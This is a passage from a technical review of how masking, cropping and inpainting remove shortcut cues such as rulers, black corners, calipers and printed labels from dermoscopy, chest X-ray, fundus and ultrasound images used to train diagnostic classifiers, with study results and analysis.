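Covering rulers, hair and dark corners requires a separate mask for each and leaves any unnoticed shortcut in place. A broader remedy uses a single mask to keep the lesion and replace all other pixels. This removes every shortcut in the surrounding skin, known or unknown, but not a hair or ruler that lies across the lesion. *Skin Deep Unlearning* states that artefacts often interfere with the programs that outline lesions, and that few groups use this remedy because the surrounding skin may help with classification. NoiseCrop hid the surroundings only at test time, whereas the experiments below also train on the edited images.

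### Four ways to hide the surrounding skin

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag tested the remedy in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*. They trained VGG16 networks to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, using either whole images or one of four edited versions, and tested each network on images edited the same way as its training images. Their main dataset, from the ISIC 2018 challenge, has 7,818 images, 14.2% of them showing melanomas. They split it into ten parts and repeated the training ten times, testing on a different part each time.

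| What the network receives | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.9% | 0.763 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Outer 30% of the image black | 88.2% | 0.781 | 0.899 | 0.937 |
| Everything outside a central circle black | 88.3% | 0.789 | 0.899 | 0.938 |
| Everything outside the lesion black | 87.0% | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| Image cropped to the lesion and enlarged | 91.1% | 0.799 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

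For the fourth row, they enlarged the lesion's outline by a tenth to keep a little skin around it. Accuracy fell to 87.0%, hardly more than the 85.8% a network would get by calling every lesion a mole. But the drop in accuracy overstates the damage, because the network found slightly more melanomas than before, though with more false alarms, and its AUC fell by only 0.018.

Cropping did about as well as leaving the image whole, although the comparison slightly favours cropping. Nunnari and colleagues left out of the cropped version 173 images whose lesion mask covered less than an eighth of the picture, usually because the outlining had failed. If the whole-image networks misclassified all 173, their accuracy on the remaining images was 93.0%, and cropping lowered accuracy by about two points. Cropping also keeps some skin in the corners of the rectangle and shows the lesion in more detail,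 so its advantage over black masks has several possible causes. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021) tested nine combinations of masking and cropping in a follow-up, *Crop it, but not too much*, and again found that cropping helped.

The other two datasets, with 900 and 170 images, were too small to show clear differences. On the 900-image set, even the whole-image networks scored 80.6%, slightly below the 80.8% that always answering "mole" would score. Nunnari and colleagues did not test images with artefacts separately, so their results do not show whether hiding the skin made the networks more reliable when a ruler or dark corner was present.

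Nunnari and colleagues also examined heatmaps of what influenced each prediction. For correctly classified moles, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the edge of the image, even where it was black. With the circular mask, this happened in all 5,974 images of correctly classified moles. The black area outside the circle is identical in every image, so it cannot help to distinguish a mole from a melanoma. They suggest that a network needs some area to activate on when it detects no sign of melanoma. If so, a heatmap that highlights the edge of an unmasked image is weak evidence of a shortcut there.

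### A lost shortcut or lost evidence

Nunnari and colleagues conclude that the drop in accuracy confirms a bias near the edges of the images, but they mention another possible explanation, that the surrounding skin helps with the diagnosis. As with digital hair removal, testing on images from the same source cannot show which explanation is correct. Either could also explain the results in *AI-based localization and classification of skin disease with erythema*, where networks trained without segmentation had the highest AUC on each of three dermoscopy datasets.

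Images from another clinic can help. Suppose that hiding the skin lowers accuracy from 90% to 86% on a network's own archive. In one case, the network loses a shortcut: the archive's clinics put rulers beside suspicious lesions, and the other clinic does not. In the other case, it loses evidence that is valid everywhere, such as sun damage. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| What the mask hid | Own archive, whole image | Own archive, lesion only | Other clinic, whole image | Other clinic, lesion only |
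|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | 90% | 86% | 74% | 82% |
| Real evidence | 90% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Hiding the skin around the lesion improves accuracy at the other clinic only if a misleading shortcut in the skin hurts accuracy more than real evidence there helps it. The test fails if both clinics share the shortcut. It can also give a misleading result if the outlining program works badly on the new images, because the mask may then hide part of the lesion.

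### Lesion masks at other clinics

In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish melanomas from moles, either on whole images or on images with everything outside the lesion removed. One training set, HAM10000, has relatively few artefacts, and the other, from the ISIC 2017 challenge, has more. They trained each version five times and tested it on 200 images from the same source as its training set and 488 from elsewhere. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent.

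| Test images | HAM10000, whole | HAM10000, lesion only | ISIC 2017, whole | ISIC 2017, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 89.4 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| All other sources | 57.6 | 69.9 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| – the other training source | 58.9 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| – PH2, a Portuguese hospital | 63.2 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| – two German hospitals | 75.7 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 68.7 |

The first two rows fit the pattern for a lost shortcut. Removing the skin lowered accuracy on images from the same source and raised it on images from other sources. The gain was 12.3 points after training on HAM10000 but only 0.6 after training on ISIC 2017. Results are less consistent across the individual collections, because most of the 12.3-point gain comes from PH2.

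Most PH2 images have black corners, so this is the closest thing to a test on images with an artefact. Maron and colleagues cropped the corners out of the whole images and tested the same networks again. The specificity of the networks trained on HAM10000 rose from 30.9% to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell only from 95.5% to 93.5%. Cropping achieved about three quarters of the improvement from removing all the skin. Cropping also changes the resolution and may cut into a lesion, but the corners probably caused most of the false alarms.

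The AUC on PH2 rose only from 0.894 with whole images to 0.928 with the lesions alone. The networks had already ranked the PH2 lesions fairly well, but the corners seem to have raised nearly all the melanoma scores, so harmless moles crossed the threshold too. A different threshold could have prevented many of the false alarms without any masking.

For the networks trained on ISIC 2017, cropping the corners also raised specificity, from 85.4% to 89.4%, but lowered sensitivity from 82.0% to 67.5%. The corners had apparently been raising melanoma scores there as well, which happened to help the networks find cancers.

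On images from the two German hospitals, removing the skin lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 5.9 points. Maron and colleagues suspect badly drawn outlines, but had no correct outlines to check them against. Bad outlines are a poor explanation for the networks trained on ISIC 2017, because their AUC on these images rose from 0.814 to 0.880. Those networks ranked the lesions better without the skin, but their balanced accuracy fell because the threshold no longer suited their outputs. For the networks trained on HAM10000, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.825, so the cause could be either bad outlines or the loss of useful evidence in the skin.

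The style of an outline can matter as much as its correctness. When Maron and colleagues replaced the program's outlines of the PH2 test images with ones a dermatologist had drawn by hand, the specificity of the lesion-only networks trained on ISIC 2017 fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. They suggest that the program leaves a typical margin of skin or draws unusually smooth edges, and that the networks had adapted to these features. A clinic that changed its outlining program without retraining the classifier might therefore see many more false alarms.

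### Lesions, backgrounds and frequencies

Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, trained classifiers on whole images, on lesions only and on backgrounds only. The images came from ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, and bounding boxes separated the lesions from the backgrounds. Training on whole images gave the best results, so the background adds something that the lesion alone does not, but this could again be either a shortcut or real evidence.

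They also filtered the images by frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as the overall colour of a lesion or its contrast with the skin. High frequencies are fine details, such as hairs, ruler marks and thin pigment lines. They found that low frequencies were essential for predicting melanoma. Blurring removes mainly high frequencies, so a blurred region may keep much of what a classifier uses, such as the colour of a lesion or the darkness of a corner.

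In the third experiment, a diffusion model added one kind of artefact at a time to an image. Comparing a classifier's predictions for the original and edited images measures its response to that artefact, together with its response to any traces the generator leaves. The classifiers responded most to ink, rulers and patches. Ink hardly correlates with melanoma in ISIC 2019, so a classifier may react strongly even to an artefact that barely helps predict the diagnosis.

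### Hiding the lesion instead

The reverse edit hides the part that a doctor would examine and keeps the rest. If a network trained on such images still does better than chance, the visible part may contain a shortcut, such as a ruler. But it may also contain real signs of disease, or the network may be using the outline of the hidden area.

The outline of an organ or lesion can be diagnostic evidence, unlike the outline of a sticker. A black silhouette of a melanoma still shows the lesion's size, asymmetry and irregular border, which are all warning signs. On a chest X-ray, the heart lies between the lungs, so masks over both lungs leave a gap shaped partly by the heart. Doctors usually call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. If the gap at the heart is 15 centimetres wide and the chest is 27, the ratio is 0.56, and the heart can be identified as enlarged from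 the outlines of the masks alone.

When a classifier receives only the lesion, the lesion's true outline is legitimate evidence and should stay. The outline is a source of error, however, in experiments that test whether the surroundings contain a shortcut.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the medical information step by step. They used the same archive and atlas images as in the later work on seven artefacts, and trained an Inception-v4 network on each of these versions:

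| Version | Hidden in black | Evidence about the lesion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Nothing | All |
| Only skin | The lesion, along its outline | Border, symmetry and size |
| Box | A rectangle around the lesion | Approximate size |
| Large box | At least 250 × 250 of the 299 × 299 pixels | Almost none |

Performance fell from each version to the next but stayed well above chance. Nunnari and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.88 for whole images and 0.74 for the large box, which hides about 70% of the image. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on completely black images. Its AUC was 0.50, so the 0.74 must come from something in the edited images.

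The rectangle rules out the lesion's border as the explanation, and the large box is meant to rule out its size as well. However, lesions too big for the large box kept a bigger one of their own, so an oversized box still indicated a large lesion. How much could this explain? If a share a of the melanomas and a share b of the benign lesions have oversized boxes, knowing only whether the box is oversized gives an AUC of

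0.5 + (a − b)/2

For box size alone to produce 0.74, oversized boxes would have to be 48 percentage points more common among melanomas. That difference seems too large for size to be the whole explanation.

Real signs in the skin are harder to rule out. Bissoto and colleagues think they are unlikely, because nothing on dermatologists' checklists would still be visible in the boxed images. But Maron and colleagues point out that extra blood vessels in the surrounding skin, and sun-damaged or aged skin, are associated with a higher risk of cancer. Asking dermatologists to diagnose the boxed images would have helped settle this. The 2019 experiment compares its networks with 157 German dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.67, but they were judging 100 whole images from the archive. Those images may have been harder. On the atlas, where many cases are textbook examples, a standard seven-point checklist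 reaches 0.917.

Bissoto and colleagues also trained networks on the archive and tested them on the atlas. The networks still did better than chance with the large box. An artefact found in only one of the collections could not explain this, but a shared artefact or real signs in the skin could, and testing on an external set cannot show which is responsible. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share a bias.

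In another experiment, they gave the network a map instead of the image. The map showed the lesion's outline and five structures inside it that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network. The network did worse with this map than with images that showed only the healthy skin around a black box. This suggests that the area of healthy skin contained a stronger clue in this dataset than the lesion's outline. It does not prove that the structures are useless, because the map shows them only roughly and a network pretrained on photographs may adapt poorly to flat areas of grey.

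### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, combined both kinds of masking. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, to detect five conditions:

- an enlarged heart
- pneumonia
- atelectasis, a partial collapse of a lung
- pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall
- effusion, fluid in the same space

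The training images came in five versions: whole, without the lungs, with only the lungs, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their outline. The rectangle removes the lungs' shape and also covers the heart, which masks that follow the outline leave visible.

When training and test images had the same masking, all five versions worked. For effusion, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle hidden, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. The lungs' outline cannot explain this result, although the size of the rectangle might provide a little information about the patient.

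Sourget and colleagues also tried to predict disease without an image, using a simple statistical model fitted to the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, so the direction can be a clue to disease. This model had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and between 0.70 and 0.77 for the other conditions. The networks did better than this model even with the lungs hidden, so they must have used more than these three facts.

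To check whether the visible parts contained real signs of disease, the researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. This is good evidence that the networks used something other than the signs doctors rely on, but it is not conclusive. Only one person took part, and the resident found some of the whole images difficult too, partly because the beam direction was not given. A network may also detect real signs that are too faint for people to see.

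Heatmaps for an enlarged heart highlighted pacemakers in some images. A pacemaker often accompanies heart disease but does not enlarge the heart, so it is a shortcut that a doctor can recognise and mask. In images without lungs, the heatmaps also highlighted unremarkable areas at the edge of the picture, and nobody could draw a mask for a clue like that.

The networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to or below 0.5. Networks trained on lungs alone did well on these lung-only images, so the lungs must contain useful information. The whole-image networks either had learned to rely on other areas or could not cope with the unfamiliar fill.

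Widening the masks helped to locate those areas. When the researchers gradually uncovered the area around the lungs, performance approached that on whole images only at a large dilation factor of 50. When they instead hid the lungs and widened the hidden area, performance on most conditions fell most at a factor of 100 or more, with most of the image hidden. The clues therefore lay both near the lungs and near the edge of the image. Those near the lungs may be partly legitimate, since fluid collects just outside the lung and could fall outside its mask.

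### Eye images without the optic disc

The same experiment on eye images gave a different result. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a pale hollow in the middle, the cup, and a cup that is large relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu dataset, taken with three types of camera. These are the AUCs for networks trained and tested with the same masking:

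| Visible part | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, precise outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, precise outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks were close to guessing, which suggests that the surroundings contain no strong shortcut. In both pairs, the networks scored 0.14 higher with the precise outline than with the rectangle, so the outline seems to help, although some of the difference may be chance with so few images.

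The outline shows the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. To test whether the networks used disc size, Sourget and colleagues widened the masks in the glaucoma images only. For the networks that received only the disc, the smallest widening they tried raised the AUC to 1.0, a perfect separation of the two classes. They conclude that disc size affects the predictions. But widening the mask also uncovers a thin ring of retina around the disc, and the networks may have reacted to the ring. In images without the disc, widening the hole reveals nothing new, and the AUC still rose until the masks became very large, which supports the explanation based on size.

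Disc size varies between populations, so a network that uses it could work less well for groups that are rare in the training data. A heatmap would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly highlight the disc. Hiding everything but the disc would not solve the problem either, and a precise mask may even make disc size easier to measure.

The rest of the eye may contain evidence of glaucoma even if a network performs poorly without the disc. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) obtained good results with the disc removed. Glaucoma also damages the nerve fibres that cross the retina on their way to the disc, so a network may be able to detect real signs there. Chákṣu may be too small for a network to learn them.

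### Testing the masked networks on other hospitals' images

Sourget and colleagues expected that networks trained on images with the lungs or the optic disc hidden would fail on images from other sources, because shortcuts tend to be specific to one dataset. They tested all the networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection, and on 18,000 eye photographs from AIROGS, a glaucoma screening challenge. The table shows the AUCs.

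| Visible in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Only the lungs or disc | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Only a rectangle around them | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Everything except the lungs or disc | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
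| Everything except the rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Networks trained without the lungs or the disc performed almost at chance, but those trained on the lungs or the disc alone did little better. Training on whole images gave the best result for four of the six conditions. By the reasoning used for skin lesions, this would mean that the surroundings contain evidence that is valid in both countries.

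That conclusion would be premature, because all the external test images were whole. A network trained only on lungs may have scored low just because its training images had no shoulders, heart or printed hospital markers, a disadvantage that networks trained on whole images didn't have. Maron and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the surrounding skin from the external images too. The chest and eye networks would also need to be tested on external images with the surroundings hidden before anyone could tell whether hiding them in training had made the networks more reliable.

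## Text and calipers in fetal ultrasound scans

Hiding everything outside an organ doesn't remove shortcuts that lie on the organ itself, as they often do in ultrasound scans. To measure a fetus, the person doing the scan freezes the picture, places small crosses called calipers on the structure being measured and often adds text. The machine saves these marks as part of the image. Mikolaj and colleagues compared six ways of removing these marks before training a classifier.

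### What the marks reveal

The classifier sorts scans from the last three months of pregnancy into four classes. Three are standard planes, the prescribed cross-sections of the head, abdomen and femur (thigh bone) that doctors use to estimate a fetus's weight. The fourth class, "other", contains all other views.

The text on a scan may name the body part. Even without text, the shape of the measurement marks indicates the body part, because doctors usually measure a femur along a straight line between two calipers, and a head or abdomen with an ellipse around it. A network can therefore classify marked scans without learning any anatomy. It would then fail during the examination, before anyone has placed a caliper, which is when the software is most useful.

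Collecting new scans without marks would avoid the problem but yield far fewer images. Mikolaj and colleagues also want to use national screening archives because these can be linked to records of patients' later health, which a network would need in order to learn about rare diseases.

### Finding and filling the yellow pixels

Cropping removes most of the grey and blue text in the top right corner. The scan fills a cone on a black background, so the program finds the cone and blacks out everything around it. This leaves the yellow marks inside the cone, which need a mask.

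The program finds the calipers by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and brightness. A typical scan pixel is grey, with three equal values such as 130, so its saturation is zero. A caliper pixel with the values 230, 220 and 40 has a yellow hue and a saturation of 83%. Thresholds on hue and saturation separate the two easily. The program then widens the mask of caliper pixels by one pixel on every side.

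| Fill | New content | Pixels it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Black | The whole rectangle around each connected mark |
| Noise | Random greys that match the surroundings | The mask |
| Bilinear interpolation | Weighted averages of nearby known pixels | The mask |
| Fast marching | Estimates that spread inwards from the border | The mask |
| U-Net | Output of a trained network | The whole scan |
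| GAN | Output of a trained network | The whole scan |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that turns one image into another of the same size. To learn to remove marks, it needs pairs of scans with and without them. Mikolaj and colleagues had no clean versions of their marked scans, so they used the interpolated versions as targets. The GAN, a generative adversarial network, came from research on erasing text from ordinary photographs. They made its training pairs by pasting marks at random positions onto interpolated scans.

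### Results with six fills

For each fill, Mikolaj and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B3 ten times on resampled data from each of two training sets. One set had 2,830 scans, all with marks, and the other had 2,788 scans, of which 23% had no marks. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 423 marked and 391 unmarked scans from the same national programme, and on 9,056 unmarked scans from another country.

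| Fill | All marked: internal, marks | All marked: internal, no marks | All marked: external | 23% unmarked: internal, marks | 23% unmarked: internal, no marks | 23% unmarked: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 97.0 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| Black box | 96.3 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 80.9 |
| Noise | 95.8 | 92.9 | 80.6 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 82.9 |
| Interpolation | 96.1 | 93.7 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 82.8 |
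| Fast marching | 96.7 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
| U-Net | 96.5 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 96.9 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| GAN | 95.9 | 92.7 | 80.4 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 83.0 |

After training on marked scans alone, the baseline scored 11.4 points lower on unmarked internal scans than on marked ones. The gap was 4.6 points with black boxes and between 2.4 and 3.2 points with the other fills.

The marks may not explain the whole gap, because the unmarked scans were also of lower quality. Doctors mark only the frames they choose for measurement. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the marked head scans averaged 3.8 and the unmarked ones 2.9, with similar differences for the abdomen and femur. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy on unmarked scans stayed slightly lower even after the marks were removed from the training set. But image quality cannot explain the differences between fills, since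 every network was tested on the same 391 scans. Training with fast marching fills produced about 32 more correct answers than the baseline.

Including real unmarked scans in the training set helped much less, raising the baseline's accuracy on unmarked internal scans by 1.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. More than three quarters of the training scans were still marked, so the network could apparently keep using the marks.

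#### Visible boxes

Like the grey ovals over stickers, black boxes leak class information because they stay where the marks were. Two small boxes at the ends of a bone still suggest a femur. A network that relies on the boxes should do badly when every training scan has them and the test scans have none. Yet black boxes achieved about three quarters of the improvement that fast marching did. The boxes hide the text, and the pattern they leave may be a weaker clue than a printed word, or harder to learn.

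The remaining difference of 2.1 points between black boxes and fast marching is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Leakage is a plausible explanation, but the boxes also hide more anatomy. For example, a measuring line 250 pixels long and 3 wide, running diagonally along a femur, covers about 750 pixels. If the line forms one connected piece, the box around it could measure 200 by 150 pixels and cover 30,000. Filling only the masked pixels with black would have separated the two effects. So would training a classifier on the boxes alone, which is how Rong and colleagues measured leakage from explanation masks.

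#### Why the networks did no better than interpolation

Mikolaj and colleagues offer two explanations. The U-Net and the GAN redraw the entire scan, so they may damage parts that had no marks. They also learn a general ultrasound texture, which may suit a particular spot less well than the neighboring pixels do.

Another possible reason is that the U-Net learned to reproduce interpolated scans, so it had little chance of surpassing interpolation. The GAN's targets were also interpolated scans. Thin marks also leave little room for improvement, since known tissue lies only a few pixels away on either side. The result may therefore not carry over to stickers or other large regions.

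### Why the external scans showed no benefit

On the scans from the other country, no fill made a clear difference when all the training scans had marks. When 23% of the training scans had no marks, all six fills scored below the baseline's 84.7%. The difference from the baseline had a p-value of 0.013 for black boxes and 0.011 for the U-Net.

Neither of these two results is significant under a common correction for multiple comparisons, which for six fills requires a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. All six comparisons also use the same ten baseline runs, so if those runs happened to go well, every fill would look harmful. But chance does not easily explain why fills that helped so much on unmarked internal scans did not help on unmarked external ones.

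One hypothesis is that a network trained on scans with an ellipse around the head or a line along the femur tends to classify scans without these marks as "other". This class makes up 10% of the unmarked internal scans and 47% of the external ones. If the network misclassified an extra 10% of the standard planes but recognised an extra 10% of the other views, it would lose about 8 points on the internal scans and less than 1 on the external ones. Removing the marks from training would then bring a large gain on the internal scans and almost none on the external ones, which matches the results.

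The same tendency could explain the baseline's lead after mixed training, if most of the unmarked training scans were "other" views. The network would then have learned directly that a scan without marks is probably "other". Mikolaj and colleagues don't report the classes of those scans or the accuracy for each class, either of which would help test this explanation.

The external collection also differs from the training data in ways that no fill can correct. It includes second-trimester scans, which the training data lacked, and its "other" class probably contains different views. Errors from these differences could hide a modest benefit from the fills. The fills could also have done harm, but that harm would have to affect foreign scans and not domestic ones, where every fill still gained at least 5 points after mixed training.

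### The same scan before and after marking

Comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same scan avoids the problem of image quality. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, using networks that outline organs. They used 3,775 scans of the fetal head, abdomen and femur and of the mother's cervix, 80% of them for training.

They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, given here as a percentage, so identical outlines score 100. They first compared the ordinary network's outlines with a doctor's, on marked test scans and on the same scans after inpainting. They then used 110 screen recordings in which someone froze the picture and added the marks. A network's outline should stay the same throughout each of these recordings because the underlying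 scan does not change.

| View | Match with doctor, marks visible | Match with doctor, marks inpainted | Before and after marking, ordinary training | Before and after marking, inpainted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

The fill itself may have caused some of the drop between the first two columns of scores. The recordings need no fill, so they are better evidence that the ordinary network relied on the marks and that training on inpainted scans greatly reduced that reliance. However, the scores on the recordings measure only consistency, so a network that always drew the same wrong outline would score 100. Lin and colleagues do not compare the retrained network's outlines with a doctor's.

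#### Thyroid scans

An earlier experiment measured both accuracy and reliance on the marks. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on 1,791 marked scans to find nodules, which are lumps in the thyroid gland. The calipers sit on a nodule's edge, so they reveal exactly where it is. For testing, the researchers collected 668 unmarked scans and had doctors add marks to copies of them. The scores are average precision, counting a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true regions is at least 30% of their combined area.

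| Training scans | Test scans with marks | The same scans without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks left in | 99.5 | 27.5 |
| Marks removed by hand in Photoshop | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Marks inpainted by a trained network | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Some marks removed, false ones added elsewhere | 98.6 | 76.2 |

The first detector would have seemed almost perfect if tested only on marked scans. Training with false marks taught the last detector not to treat every caliper as a sign of a nodule, but it still scored 22 points higher on scans with real marks than on scans without them. Inpainting nearly closed that gap and gave the best score on unmarked scans. The inpainted spots all lay around nodules, so the detector could have learned to detect nodules by traces of the inpainting. It evidently did not depend on them much, because it scored well on the unmarked test scans, which contained none.

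*Improving the Segmentation Accuracy of Ovarian-Tumor Ultrasound Images Using Image Inpainting* reports smaller gains. Training on inpainted scans raised the accuracy of tumour outlines on clean images from 71.5% to 76.1% with a U-Net and from 61.1% to 66.7% with PSPNet.

#### Marks that reappear when the network is in use

Removing marks from the training set does not guarantee that a network will ignore them later. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, Lu, She and colleagues (2025) removed the marks from liver scans and trained one network to detect lesions and another to classify them as malignant or not. On scans with the marks left in, the detector was more accurate than on clean scans, but the classifier was less accurate overall. The researchers suggest that the marks showed the detector where the lesion was but covered features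 that the classifier needed.

The detector's improvement is surprising because it was trained on scans with the marks removed. Bright crosses may make the area around a lesion stand out, or the removal program may have missed some marks in the training set. Nauta and colleagues' classifier also still reacted to stickers after retraining. A hospital that uses such networks on stored scans should therefore remove the marks from those scans too.

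#### Newer removal programs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo-DM*, collected about 20,000 pairs of scans with and without marks, so a removal network can train on real clean targets instead of interpolated ones. Detectors trained on marked scans did worse on clean test scans than detectors trained on clean ones, and removing the marks with Echo-DM narrowed the gap substantially.

The pairs also show how much a fill differs from the hidden tissue. Around the marks, the typical error was roughly 24 grey levels out of 255 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12 with the main version of Echo-DM. Giving Stable Diffusion the true mask instead of a predicted one reduced its error only to about 20, so most of the error came from the fill rather than from misplaced masks. Wang and colleagues warn that large marks over subtle anatomy leave too little visible context for a reliable reconstruction.

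Many groups now routinely remove marks. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025) combines a colour threshold with classical inpainting, much as Mikolaj and colleagues did. *USF-MAE* (2025) adds a text-recognition program, which can find grey lettering that a colour threshold would miss. However, tests of removal programs often assess only the cleaned images. *Automated Removal of Caliper Annotations from Thyroid Ultrasound Images* relies on similarity to the unmarked scan and expert inspection, neither of which can show whether a network trained on the cleaned images still detects traces of the calipers.

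### Printed labels on X-rays

Labels on X-rays usually lie beside the anatomy, so a black box over them hides little evidence. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes an experiment by Paul Yi's group on 40,561 X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands. The labels show whether the limb is the left or right one, or identify the person who took the X-ray. A network trained on the labels alone could tell abnormal from normal X-rays with an AUC of 0.638.

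Retraining with black boxes over the labels raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.857. This small gain is unexpected, because removing a shortcut usually lowers scores on images from the same source. Perhaps the network had memorised labels in its training images that were little help with new ones. In a sample of 500 test images, heatmaps highlighted the labels in 89% before retraining, and bones and other anatomy in 91% afterwards.

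According to Innovations Report's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels*, the researchers could not determine which aspect of the labels was linked to disease. This affects the choice of fill, because a black box over a label removes the technician's initials but still shows where the label was, and that position could be the aspect linked to disease.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues compared black boxes with inpainting in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). They trained networks to recognise frontal chest X-rays, a task where printed text can reveal the answer. The network trained on the original images was significantly less accurate when the text was removed. Networks trained without text did well with either fill, but training on inpainted images produced the heatmaps that overlapped least with the areas where text had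 been.

The text-removal program erased all text from 88.5% of the images and left some or all of it in 2.7%. The other 8.9% had no text. In about one image in 200, the program mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs.

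## Traces that diffusion inpainting leaves in the whole image

Many of the problems described so far come from fills that look slightly wrong, but the most common kind of diffusion inpainting also changes the pixels outside the mask. A classifier could use these changes to recognise edited images even if every fill looked perfect. Diffusion models can now fill a hole so convincingly that people rarely notice, and medical researchers have started using them. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) lists 18 studies that use them to remove artefacts, including dark spots and jewellery.

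### From image to code and back

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, do not work on pixels directly. They inpaint an image in four steps:

1. An encoder network compresses the whole image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent code. Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks each side of the image eightfold and keeps four numbers for each position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels therefore goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.
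2. The program shrinks the mask to the same grid and replaces the masked part of the code with random noise.
3. A second network removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the visible part of the code and usually by a text prompt.
4. A decoder network turns the complete code back into pixels.

The decoder redraws every pixel, so the edit formula's term for the original image, (1 − m) ⊙ x, is missing. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the output is

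x' = D(denoise(E(x), m))

Even if the third step leaves the visible part of the code untouched, the pixels there have still gone through a 48-fold compression.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured how diffusion inpainting changes the unmasked part of photographs. They compared frequency spectra, which describe the balance of low and high frequencies in an image. The table shows how much the spectrum outside the mask differed from the original photograph's.

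| Processing | Distance from the original | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder only | 17.9 | 97.3% |
| Diffusion steps added, visible code held fixed | 18.2 | 98.9% |
| Complete inpainting | 18.4 | 100% |

Nearly all of the shift therefore comes from compressing and redrawing the image, and would occur even without inpainting. The changes outside the mask were each tiny but made up 43% of the total change in pixel values. Half of the masks in the collection covered less than about 4% of the image.

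The size of the trace depends on the model. Nebioglu and colleagues measured the difference each model left outside the mask. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.41, its successor SDXL scored 2.18, and FLUX.1 Fill, which keeps 16 numbers per position instead of four, scored 1.63. RePaint, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, scored zero but took about nine minutes for a 256 by 256 pixel image, while the latent models took less than 30 seconds.

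### Why the fine noise disappears

A photograph contains random noise from the camera sensor. This noise is hard to compress because the noise in one pixel doesn't help predict the noise in its neighbours, so a small code retains little of it. The decoder therefore has to produce pixels with little information about the original noise.

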